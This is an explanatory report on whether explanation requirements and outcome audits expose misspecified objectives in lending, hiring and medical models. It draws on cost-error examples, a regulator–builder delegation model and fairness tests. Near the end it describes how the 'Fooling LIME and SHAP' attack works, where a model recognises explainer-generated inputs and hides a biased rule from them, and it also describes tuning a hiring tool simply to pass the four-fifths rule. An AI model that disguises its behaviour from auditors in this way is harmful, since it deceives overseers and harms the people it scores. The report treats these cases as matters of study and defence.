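# Explanation Requirements and Outcome Audits as Remedies for Misspecified Objectives in Credit, Hiring and Medicine

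## What is a misspecified objective, and how might explanations or audits expose it?

A misspecified objective is a training target or error measure that does not match the harms and benefits people care about. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets loans, employers use them to sort job applicants, and hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care. To build such a model, somebody chooses a quantity that the organisation already records, such as repayment, past hiring decisions or medical spending, and a computer searches for the formula that best predicts it. If that quantity is a poor stand-in for what matters, the model can predict it accurately and still do harm.

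Regulators have responded with explanation requirements and outcome audits. An explanation requirement is a legal duty to give reasons for a decision, or information on how a model works, to the person affected, the user or a regulator. US lenders, for instance, must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. An outcome audit tests a model's results on a population, for example by counting how many men and how many women a hiring tool lets through. Supporters of each hope it will, among other things, expose misspecified objectives. How likely each is to do so depends on where the objective goes wrong.

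### How a model gets its objective

Training starts from a table of past cases. Each row holds facts about one person, called features (such as income, years of experience or blood pressure), and a label, which records the outcome to predict. A loss function scores the model's predictions against the labels. When a borrower defaults, the penalty is larger if the model predicted a 5% chance of default than if it predicted 90%. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to minimize the average penalty over the whole table. The finished model outputs a probability for each new person, and somebody picks a decision threshold that turns the probability into an action, such as refusing every applicant whose predicted risk of default exceeds 20%.

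So people have to make at least three choices that the data do not determine, namely the label, the loss and the threshold. The label is usually the least clear-cut. Banks do not record *creditworthiness* directly, and *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the usual substitute, which is the probability of missing a loan payment. An employer filling a sales job could predict annual sales figures or how well the applicant will work with others, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) cites research in which the choice of target widened or narrowed the gap in selection rates between groups. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, add that an employer may choose a target that suits the business but still produces an avoidable disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, which requires no proof of intent.

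For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. The interviewees mostly chose a target by working backwards from the data they had. They wanted it to be valid, but also simple, easy to predict, portable to other settings and cheap to obtain, and they often replaced a candidate that failed on one of these criteria. The sample is small and includes no one in lending or hiring, so it can't establish how often practitioners sacrifice validity, but the interviews show how a wrong target can arise without anyone intending it. Guerdan and colleagues also note that nearly all the software toolkits for this work, including those for explaining models and checking their fairness, are used only after someone has chosen the target.

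### Four ways to miss the real cost

The most familiar failure is a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in training in place of the one that matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this a "target of convenience" in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their fairness textbook. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) describes how St George's Medical School used an algorithm trained on its own earlier admissions decisions. The school withdrew the algorithm because it screened out women and racial minorities, as the earlier decisions had.

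An accurate label can also be the wrong one to predict. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home. The death records were accurate, but doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, so the data made asthma look like a sign of low risk. The records showed who died under the care they actually received, whereas the doctors needed to know who would die if everyone got the same care.

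An objective can also be misspecified when one kind of error does more harm than the other but the training or the decision threshold treats them alike. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general theory of learning under unequal penalties. A standard teaching example in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn uses German credit records and assigns a penalty of 5 for accepting a bad borrower and 1 for refusing a good one.

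Sometimes the loss function omits a relevant concern. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) imagine a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores how likely patients are to keep taking the treatment. Such a system may recommend a treatment that patients stop taking.

Finally, the population a model is used on may differ from the one in its training data. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) count this among the recurring shortcomings of decisions based on predictions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a credit example: borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. Once enough people do this, a low ratio no longer indicates the same risk as it did when the lender trained the model. The pneumonia model had the same problem. If hospitals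 had used it to decide admissions, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made them appear low-risk.

The organisation's own goal may also be at fault, although all four failures are described as if the goal were sound and only the formal version failed to capture it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that a health system whose algorithm predicted spending instead of medical need may simply have wanted to cut spending. If so, a better label would not resolve the dispute over the goal itself.

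### When the model with more errors is the better one

Errors that cause unequal harm are the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Suppose a hospital can choose between two models to screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill.

| | Ill patients caught | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 420 |
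| Model B | 90 | 10 | 150 | 160 | 250 |

A is more accurate than B, 94% to 84%, but even a rule that flagged nobody would be right 90% of the time, and it would miss every ill patient. B does less total harm if a miss is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If *r* is that ratio, the harm is 40*r* + 20 for A and 10*r* + 150 for B, and the two are equal at *r* = 13/3. The patients' records don't give the value of *r*, so somebody has to decide how bad a missed illness is.

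The same ratio determines the right threshold. Flagging a patient whose probability of illness is *p* has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × 1 from a possible false alarm, and not flagging them has an expected loss of *p* × 10 from a possible miss. Flagging therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The threshold would be 50% if both errors counted equally, and it is one sixth with the German credit weights of 5 and 1. These thresholds are right only if the probabilities are trustworthy, so that about 30 in every 100 patients with a score of 30% turn out to be ill. A and B could even be one model with two thresholds. Moving from A to B would then flag 160 more people, 30 of them ill. The 130 extra false alarms would outweigh the 30 avoided misses if all errors counted the same, but not if a miss counted ten times as much.

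Suppose one of the 40 patients whom A missed asks for an explanation. The hospital writes back that the patient's age and normal blood count kept the score below the cut-off. This is true, but a healthy patient whom A rightly passed over might get the same letter. The letter doesn't mention the other 39 missed patients or how much weight the hospital gave to missing ill patients. Collecting the letters of everyone A passed over would help only if someone also found out which of them were ill, which would be an audit.

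A letter that states the cut-off is a partial exception. If the letter gave the patient's risk as 20% and the cut-off as 50%, a doctor who already thought a miss ten times worse than a false alarm could object to the cut-off. But the cut-off is the same for every patient, so a hospital that publishes it is disclosing part of its objective, which is more than the reasons for one decision.

### Why people ask for explanations

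There is nonetheless a serious argument connecting explanations with bad objectives. Lipton notes that the usual measures of a model's quality need only its predictions and the true labels, so if people also want an interpretation, they must care about something those measures leave out. He argues that demand for interpretability arises from a mismatch between the formal objective and what matters in practice. A hiring algorithm, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and legality together, but engineers usually cannot optimise ethics or legality directly, so people ask to see the reasoning.

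This argument explains why people want explanations, but it does not show that explanations give them what they want, and Lipton is quite sceptical that they do. Many are post-hoc explanations, which are simplified accounts of a complex model's output that a separate method produces after training. Developers who tune these to satisfy an audience may produce accounts that are plausible but misleading. For some problems, Lipton would rather repair the objective with richer loss functions and cost-sensitive learning, which in the screening example would mean writing the number ten into the objective.

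Doshi-Velez and Kim are more hopeful about explanations. They trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness in how people have formalised a problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Statisticians can quantify the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but a goal that nobody wrote down produces a bias that nobody has measured. They argue that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible, because a person who finds one of the reasons odd can realise that something is missing from the problem as stated. They also say that explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it. The second exception gives audits a substantial role.

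The pneumonia project is probably the best illustration of Doshi-Velez and Kim's mechanism. A neural network predicted deaths well and showed no sign of a problem. A second algorithm, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The computer scientists learned the cause by asking physicians about the rule. This worked only because the rule accurately described what the algorithm had extracted from the data, the flaw was visible in the rule, and the readers knew enough medicine to find it strange. An explanation that fails any of these conditions will not expose a misspecified objective. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose testing explanations by giving them to real experts doing the real task and measuring whether the experts find more errors or discriminate less.

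### One decision, the whole model, or the choice of objective

The readable rule about asthma described a pattern across all patients, whereas the hospital's letter in the screening example described a single patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these global and local interpretability, and suggest that global knowledge matters more for detecting bias and local knowledge for justifying a particular decision. Most people who receive a legally required explanation have a particular decision to complain about.

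A post-hoc method can explain a whole model, or the model can be interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to read its whole decision rule. Either approach may reveal an absurd pattern, but a model with a bad target may not contain one. A formula for predicting medical spending would probably use much the same ages and diagnoses as a formula for predicting medical need, and a reader could check every line without finding anything objectionable. According to a summary of Tal's work from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people commonly mistake this kind of error for a transparency problem, when it "affects opaque and transparent models alike".

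The choice of objective can be explained separately, without any special technique. A lender could state in a few lines which outcome it predicts, why it chose that outcome, how it weighs a bad loan against a lost customer, and what cutoff it uses. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that debate should focus on the choice of objective. Committee members writing rules by hand argue over criteria and their weights, but when a computer derives the rules from data, the argument is largely about the target. The lender's statement would immediately expose the fault in model A to anyone who disagreed with weighing bad loans and lost customers equally. It would help less with problems nobody had considered, and it would not reveal that the population had changed.

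### Two kinds of outcome audit

Outcome audits also come in two kinds. A disparity test compares selection, approval or pricing between groups. Performance validation compares a model's predictions with what later happened, in the setting where the model is used.

The most common disparity test uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 men and 30 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with other federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had passed 36 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the tool would have met the threshold. The threshold is a rule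 of thumb, and agencies may act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, or discount larger gaps that are based on small numbers. For example, with ten applicants in each group, selecting three men and two women also gives a ratio of 0.67, but selecting one more woman would close the gap.

Under the same guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must normally show that the procedure is valid, for example with data linking scores to important elements of job performance. Among procedures of roughly equal validity, the employer should use the one with the smaller impact, which lawyers now call the less discriminatory alternative. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), named after the federal statute on job discrimination, discusses how these requirements might apply to automated hiring tools.

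The guidelines' legal footing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards race-based decisions. It acknowledged that they were still in effect. The federal government's personnel office dropped its references to them from 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable is for final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Rescission would remove one reason to calculate an impact ratio, though anyone could still do so.

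The two audits miss different kinds of bad objectives. If model A misses ill men and ill women at the same rate and flags men and women equally often, its impact ratio is 1.0 even though its cost is still 420. Performance validation would reveal the 40 misses and 20 false alarms, and a hospital that assigned a cost to each type of error would see the problem.

Validation can also fail if the auditor checks predictions against the same proxy that the developer trained on. Coston warns that a model may pass such a test, or satisfy group fairness criteria, while predicting the wrong quantity. Black patients in the US typically get a skin cancer diagnosis at a later stage, as Tal points out, so a model could match every biopsy result on file and still be poor at detecting early cancer in those patients. Lenders see repayment only from the applicants they approve, a problem statisticians call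 selective labels, so they never learn which refused applicants would have repaid.

Coston proposes a partial remedy, a statistical test of whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome, such as grades, better than one it should not be predicting, such as race. In a trial on admissions data, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing to pass is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference, but it gives developers a reason to re-examine the target.

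### Other purposes, and how to judge this one

Explanations serve purposes besides exposing bad objectives. A borrower who is told she was refused over an unpaid debt may know that the debt is someone else's, and can have the file corrected. Reasons also give people something to contest, though Lipton notes that this works only if the reasons are clear enough to be proved false and someone will change the decision if they are. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that organisations with power over people's lives owe them a justification out of respect, even where another employer or lender might say yes. A reason may do all of this well without exposing a bad objective, so explanation requirements would still have a use if they turned out to be poor at finding misspecified objectives, and that weakness alone would not justify abolishing them.

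On the narrower purpose, explanation requirements and outcome audits have to face the same three tests.

- **Did the measure detect the gap** between the trained objective and the real cost? A regulator who finds a missing form, or a wrong entry in one person's file, has found something else.
- **Did it lead to a correction?** That means a new label, a different loss or threshold, or the withdrawal of the model. A published finding that leaves the model running as before does not count.
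- **How many systems did it reach?** A researcher with unusual access may expose one algorithm thoroughly, while a legal duty may cover every lender in a country and change none of their models.

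## What does theory say about regulating a model whose builder has different goals?

A regulator who distrusts a lender's objective can rarely build a better model herself, because the lender has the data and the engineers. She has to let the lender build the model, and she can set limits on the result. Economists call this a delegation problem, in which a principal sets the limits and an agent does the work. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021, latest version May 2024), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess study what the regulator should check when the lender uses machine learning and its model may be too complicated for her to read.

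### The regulator, the builder and the summary

The builder chooses a prediction function *f*, which turns the facts about a person, *x*, into a score. The builder and the regulator each have a utility function that ranks the possible models, and the two rankings differ. Blattner and colleagues give three examples. A hiring manager wants scores that predict job performance, while the company also wants men and women to score similarly. A lender cares how its loans perform in all economic conditions, while a financial regulator worries about recessions. A vendor tunes a medical screening tool to its own sample of patients, but the hospital that buys it treats a different mix of patients.

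The regulator sees only an "explanation" of the model *f*, which here means a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. To produce one, somebody runs the model on many people and finds the formula in, say, five variables that most closely reproduces the scores. Tools such as SHAP, which credits each input with a share of the score, also give partial summaries. These summaries lose information because many different models have the same summary.

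The regulator moves first and announces which summaries she will accept. The builder then picks the model it prefers among those that pass. To solve this game, Blattner and colleagues assume that the builder wants to minimize mean squared error (the average squared distance between prediction and outcome) and that the regulator knows the population as well as the builder does. The regulator's only disadvantage is that she can't take in the whole model.

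Write P for the principal and A for the agent. Let *x*ₛ be the few variables in the summary, *f*ᴬ the model the builder would choose if nobody interfered, and βᴬ·*x*ₛ the summary of that model. The remainder, *r*ᴬ(*x*) = *f*ᴬ(*x*) − βᴬ·*x*ₛ, is whatever the summary leaves out. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, if the regulator demands the summary βᴾ·*x*ₛ, the builder will choose

*f*(*x*) = βᴾ·*x*ₛ + *r*ᴬ(*x*).

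The builder does exactly what the regulator asks on the variables she checks and follows its own goals on everything else. It can't use the rest of the model to undo this compliance, because any part of the rest that was correlated with the checked variables would show up in the summary.

### Degrees and résumé gaps

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a manager who scores applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether their résumé has gaps. The paper uses symbols, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men have gaps. Half the applicants have degrees, and that share is the same for men and women, with or without gaps. The most accurate score adds 20 points for a degree and subtracts 12 for a gap. Women's average score is then 3.6 points lower than men's (12 × 0.3).

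The manager wants only accuracy. The company also wants to narrow the difference between men and women, and would accept up to 5 units of extra squared error to narrow it by one point. With these numbers, the paper's formula for such preferences gives the company's ideal model, which takes off only 8 points for a gap.

| Applicant | Manager's model | Company's ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, no gap | 64 | 63 |
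| Degree, gap | 52 | 55 |
| No degree, no gap | 44 | 43 |
| No degree, gap | 32 | 35 |

If the company asks for a summary in terms of degrees, the manager's model passes unchanged, because graduates average 61 and everyone else 41 under both models. A summary in terms of gaps distinguishes the two. Applicants without gaps average 54 under the manager's model and 53 under the company's, while applicants with gaps average 42 under the manager's and 45 under the company's. If the company requires averages of 53 and 45, the manager will comply, keep adding 20 points for a degree, and end up with the company's ideal model.

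The useless summary describes the manager's model better, because degrees account for 79% of the variation in its scores. A tool built to report the most important variable would therefore report degrees. Blattner and colleagues call such a tool an agnostic explainer. A targeted explainer instead uses the variables that best predict the difference between the builder's preferred scores and the regulator's, and their Theorem 2 shows that this is the best choice for the regulator. If the dispute is over unequal average scores, a targeted explainer should use the variables that best predict group membership, even if they are poor predictors of job performance.

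### When a simple model is the better choice

The company could also require the manager to use only degrees. It would then control the whole model, and the difference between men and women would disappear, along with the information in résumé gaps.

The company's total loss under each model is the lost accuracy plus a penalty of 5 units for each point of difference. The loss is 18 under the manager's own model (3.6 × 5) and 15 under the company's ideal model (3 + 2.4 × 5). It is 27 under the degree-only model, all from lost accuracy, so the company would do better to leave the manager alone than to impose that model. If the penalty were above 7.5 units a point, the degree-only model would beat the manager's own, but a check on résumé gaps would still do at least as well as either.

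Under the general condition in Theorem 1, the regulator should allow a complex model and check a summary of it if a few variables can capture the difference between her preferred model and the builder's better than they can capture her preferred model itself. Otherwise, she should require a simple model. In practice, a simple model is better if the disagreement is very large or hard to characterize, or if a simple rule predicts almost as well as a complex one.

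Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, are more sympathetic to simple models. They think post-hoc explanations are of very little value to lawmakers who want transparency, and would rather accept the loss of accuracy that sometimes comes with an interpretable model. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Blattner and colleagues don't expect anyone to understand a decision by reading the summary. In their model, the summary is just a set of numbers that the regulator can put limits on.

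Suppose the vendor's patients and the hospital's differ only in their mix, so that people with the same characteristics face the same risk in both places. The theorem then implies that a sufficiently flexible model suits both the vendor and the hospital, and the regulator has nothing to correct. A simple model would do worse because its few coefficients can't fit every kind of patient well, and the best compromise depends on the mix. The result assumes plentiful data and a vendor sample that includes every kind of patient the hospital treats. It does not apply to borrowers who raise their credit limits to improve their debt ratio, or to the pneumonia patients with asthma, because in those cases the same characteristics come to indicate a different risk.

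### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tried out the theory on about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They played both parts. As the lender, they trained a model on over 200,000 of the files to predict repayment over two years from 518 variables. They used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. As the regulator, they wanted smaller differences between minority and non-minority borrowers, whom they told apart by names and addresses, and they could check only five variables. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. These are the results on files that they had kept out of the training:

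| Model | Approval gap, in points | Gap in average score, in points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no check | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, weights set by lender | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, weights set by regulator | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted explainer, the approval gap nearly disappears, and the model still predicts better than either simple model. The simple models reduced the gap by more than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction puts the reduction at "only 1.0 percentage points", but in the detailed results 1.0 is the gap that remains under the regulator's version, after a reduction of about 3.5 points.

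The agnostic explainer removed 3.7 of the 4.5 points. In a second experiment, where the regulator worried about a recession, the choice of explainer hardly mattered. Both reduced the squared error in the bad state of the economy from 0.178 to 0.156, because the variables that predict default in general also help to identify who would default in a downturn. The targeted explainer is provably at least as good for the regulator as the agnostic one, but the size of its advantage depends on the case.

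The near-zero figure applies only to approvals at one cut-off, so I would not read too much into it. The average scores of the two groups still differ by 4.0 points, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model, and this would matter if the lender moved the cut-off or used the scores to set interest rates. The loss of accuracy is also larger than it looks. A commercially available credit score, used alone, had a squared error of 0.1031 on the same data, so by this measure the targeted check removed all the accuracy the lender had gained from its 518 variables. Blattner and colleagues do not report the approval gap for that score, so the checked model may still be the better of the two.

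### Is a targeted explainer an explanation or an audit?

The explainer describes a model through the weights on a few variables, as an explanation would, but in use it is much more like an audit. Somebody has to run the model on a population to compute it, the regulator compares the result with a required value, and no applicant learns why the model turned them down. If the regulator knows which group each person belongs to, the best explainer is the average score of each group, which is a disparity test. Blattner and colleagues called these instruments "audit tools" in a 2023 draft. Their results therefore support testing a model's behaviour at least as much as explaining it, and they lend little support to letters that give individuals reasons.

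Unlike performance validation, a targeted explainer needs no data on what happened to people afterwards, so a regulator can use it before the model makes any real decisions.

It also requires her to know what she is looking for. The company in the hiring example picks the right variable because it already knows that the manager gives no weight to the difference between men and women. Nobody would have checked how the pneumonia model treats asthma without already suspecting a problem. The theory is much more useful for correcting a known gap between objectives than for detecting an unknown one. General summaries therefore still have some use, because they may reveal a fault that nobody was looking for.

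### Making builders disclose their choices

A regulator could learn the builder's goals by requiring disclosure. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, first consider a planner who cares about equality and builds the algorithm herself. They find that this concern gives her no reason to train it differently. Biased records still contain information, so she should extract all of it and account for equality when making decisions, for example by setting a lower cut-off for a disadvantaged group. They then consider private builders, who may want to discriminate. In their model, the best regulation requires disclosure of the algorithm and places no other restriction on training. With this disclosure, algorithms produce strictly less discrimination than human decision-makers would.

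This result is more optimistic than Blattner and colleagues', mainly because the two analyses rest on different assumptions about what the regulator can learn. Disclosure is less useful if the regulator can't understand the model, or if trade secrecy keeps part of it from her.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, want builders to disclose how they developed a model as well as how it works, because they think judging the model requires both. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they should hold. Describing the rules addresses only the first problem. Readers tend to rely on intuition to decide whether a rule is defensible, but organisations often value machine learning because it finds patterns that defy intuition. The asthma rule looked absurd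 and did point to a fault, but another rule that looks just as absurd might be sound.

Their proposal would supply what the targeted explainer lacks. If the manager wrote a short note stating that the model maximised predicted performance and gave no weight to differences between men and women, the company would know what to check, though the note would not reveal problems the manager had never considered.

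### Checking inputs or checking results

Much of US fair lending law concerns which facts a lender used. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that this approach no longer works once a model can combine many variables. Gillis used Boston mortgage applications to test whether facts that lenders may not use could be predicted from the rest of the file. The AUC was 0.84 for predicting whether an applicant was above the median age and 0.90 for predicting marital status. An AUC of 0.90 means that, given one married and one unmarried applicant at random, the model would rank them correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

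Gillis also simulated a lender that predicts default. Removing race and the ten variables most correlated with it narrowed the difference in predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers but did not close it. Removing race can even widen the difference. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, a missing degree is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white borrower. A model that cannot use race has to treat the two alike, so it overstates the minority borrower's risk.

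An explanation that only lists a model's inputs is weak, because the absence of race from the list shows very little. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues nevertheless defend a statistical test of inputs, designed to stop a model from systematically penalising qualified members of protected groups. Gillis's simulation suggests that input tests in general face a difficulty, because variables can reveal race in combination even if none does so alone.

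Gillis proposes that regulators test results instead, in three stages. First, the lender chooses its inputs and algorithm. Next, the regulator applies the finished pricing rule to hypothetical borrowers. Finally, the regulator decides whether price differences between groups amount to discrimination. Gillis and Spiess had earlier proposed a similar framework and noted that it lets a regulator test a rule before any real borrower is charged under it.

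The third stage involves a value judgement. The regulator could compare prices among borrowers who are "similarly situated", but she has to decide which characteristics make two borrowers similar. If she includes everything that predicts default, she will find no impermissible difference, whatever the lender does, but if she includes only income, she may find a large one. Gillis also suggests asking whether the new model widens or narrows the differences that traditional pricing already produces. This avoids holding algorithms to a stricter standard than the methods they replace, but the standard would be weak if the regulator never updated the baseline.

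### Refused applicants and missing outcomes

Performance validation has its own problem, selective labels, which Gillis considers a particular concern in credit. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The 5% default rate suggests the model is good at choosing borrowers, but the lender doesn't know how many of the 400 people it refused would have defaulted.

| If the lender had approved the other 400 | Would have defaulted | Would have repaid | Cost of approving them | Cost of refusing them |
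|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants are risky (30% default) | 120 | 280 | 600 | 280 |
| Refused applicants are fairly safe (6% default) | 24 | 376 | 120 | 376 |

The costs use the weights from the German credit example, 5 for a bad loan and 1 for turning away a good borrower. Refusing the 400 applicants is right in the first row and wrong in the second, but the lender's records are identical in both. An auditor could find out which row applies by having the lender approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though this would mean making some bad loans. Employers have the same problem with applicants they never hired, and hospitals with patients they never tested.

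In their recession experiment, Blattner and colleagues had 50,000 files of rejected card applicants. They couldn't observe whether these people would have repaid, so they assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and none in a good one. A disparity test of approval rates needs no repayment data, but it can't show whether the refusals were justified.

Even with complete outcome data, a regulator could not tell whether bad results came from the builder's choices or from bad luck. A lender with a sound model may suffer heavy defaults in a recession. Blattner and colleagues point out that penalties based only on outcomes can arrive late and make builders too cautious. They would combine such penalties with checks before the model goes into use.

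### When the audit measures the wrong thing

An audit's measure can be misspecified in the same way as a model's objective. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that this has happened in US lending, where enforcement has focused on differences between groups in approval rates and interest rates. They want regulators to also compare how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group.

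Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each include 60 people who would repay, and a lender approves 60 from each group. In the first group, 55 of the approved applicants are creditworthy, but in the second only 42 are, perhaps because the lender's data on them are poorer. The lender has therefore refused 5 creditworthy people and made 5 bad loans in the first group, compared with 18 of each in the second. A disparity test of approvals would find nothing wrong, because the impact ratio is 1.0. The measure that Caro and colleagues favour would reveal the problem, but the auditor would need to know which refused applicants were creditworthy, which is the selective labels problem again.

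### Building a model to pass the test

Proposition 1 also describes how a builder will respond to an audit. Once the regulator fixes a measure, the builder meets the requirement in whatever way is least burdensome and pursues its own goal everywhere else. For example, the hiring tool that passed 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women had an impact ratio of 0.67. The employer could look for a better label. It could also meet the four-fifths rule without passing any more women, by keeping the old model and failing ten more men, which would lower the men's pass rate to 25% and raise the ratio to exactly 0.8.

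Gillis suggests that regulators withhold their test data from lenders until the test. This would stop a lender from tuning its model to those particular borrowers, but a lender that knows the regulator's measure can still build a model to satisfy it on almost any realistic data. If the regulator kept the measure secret as well, lenders could not know what the law required of them, and Gillis counts legal certainty for lenders among the main advantages of testing a model's results.

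## Do explanation methods report what a model responds to?

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess assume that the regulator gets an accurate summary of the lender's model. In practice, lenders and hospitals use software that estimates which facts about a person affected the score, and the estimate can be wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly identifies what the model responds to. An unfaithful explanation could hide a suspicious pattern like the asthma rule, or suggest one that isn't there. Faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient, because a faithful explanation of a model that predicts the wrong thing may still look sensible.

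### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is widely used in credit. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players, and treats the model's inputs as the players. To explain a refusal, the software compares the applicant with a reference person, such as an approved borrower, and changes the reference person's details to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order.

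Write *v*(*S*) for the score when the reference person takes on the applicant's values for a set of inputs *S* and keeps their own values for the rest. With *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the average effect of switching input *i* over all the possible orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts default from how much of their available credit people use and whether they pay on time.

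| | Credit use | Payments | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference person | Low | On time | 4% |
| Only credit use switched | High | On time | 10% |
| Only payments switched | Low | Late | 14% |
| Applicant | High | Late | 30% |

Switching credit use adds 6 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 11. Late payments add 10 or 20, so their contribution is 15. Together they account for the 26 points between the applicant and the reference person. But a reader can't tell from these two contributions that the facts are much worse in combination. Separately they would add only 16 points, and the formula splits the other 10 equally between them. Existing tools cannot directly identify such interactions, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of research by FinRegLab,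 a US non-profit that studies financial technology.

The explanation also depends on the choice of reference person. If the reference person used a lot of credit too, their risk would be 10%, late payments would account for all of the remaining 20 points, and credit use would not appear in the explanation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the general point that contributions can add up exactly even when the comparison is inappropriate. The contributions also don't determine which fact a lender should name, since high credit use can come from a high balance or a low limit.

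The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of inputs. Six groups of inputs have 64 combinations, but the 518 variables in Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's credit model have more than 10^155, so software usually has to approximate.

SHAP can help expose a bad objective if it gives a large contribution to a feature that plainly should not matter. But the calculation uses only the model's scores, not the label, the penalty for each kind of error or what later happened to the people scored. If a hospital's models of spending and of medical need happened to produce the same scores, they would have the same SHAP values.

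### Fitting a simple formula around one person

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) invents many variations on the applicant, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. If *f* is the model and *g* the simple formula, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*),

where *x*′ runs over the invented variations, π gives more weight to those close to the applicant, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in *g* then serve as the explanation. They describe how the score responds to small changes near this applicant and may be quite wrong for someone else. As with SHAP, the formula contains nothing about whether the score predicts the right outcome.

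Both methods run the model on invented records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest builder could exploit this. They started with models that decided only by race or gender, then trained a second program to tell real records from those LIME and SHAP generate. The combined model used the biased rule on real people and a harmless rule on invented records.

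In the German credit data, the biased rule used only gender, and the harmless rule used loan payments as a share of income. LIME ranked the harmless factor first for 91% of the test applicants, and the attack moved SHAP's top ranking away from gender for 85%. On two sets of crime data, where the biased rule used race, the attack kept race out of first place in every LIME explanation, and in 84% of SHAP explanations for one set and 100% for the other. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP when the harmless rule used two factors. The German credit model designed to mislead users of SHAP made the same decision as the original biased rule on only 80% of real applicants.

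This result has little relevance to honest lenders, because nobody would build such a model by accident. But a regulator can't accept SHAP or LIME output as proof of innocence from a company with something to hide. A disparity test, which compares approval rates for real men and women, would easily catch such a company, because the disguised model must still discriminate against real applicants for the deception to serve a purpose. Researchers were still working on defences for the explanation methods in 2025, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

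### Counterfactuals and principal reasons

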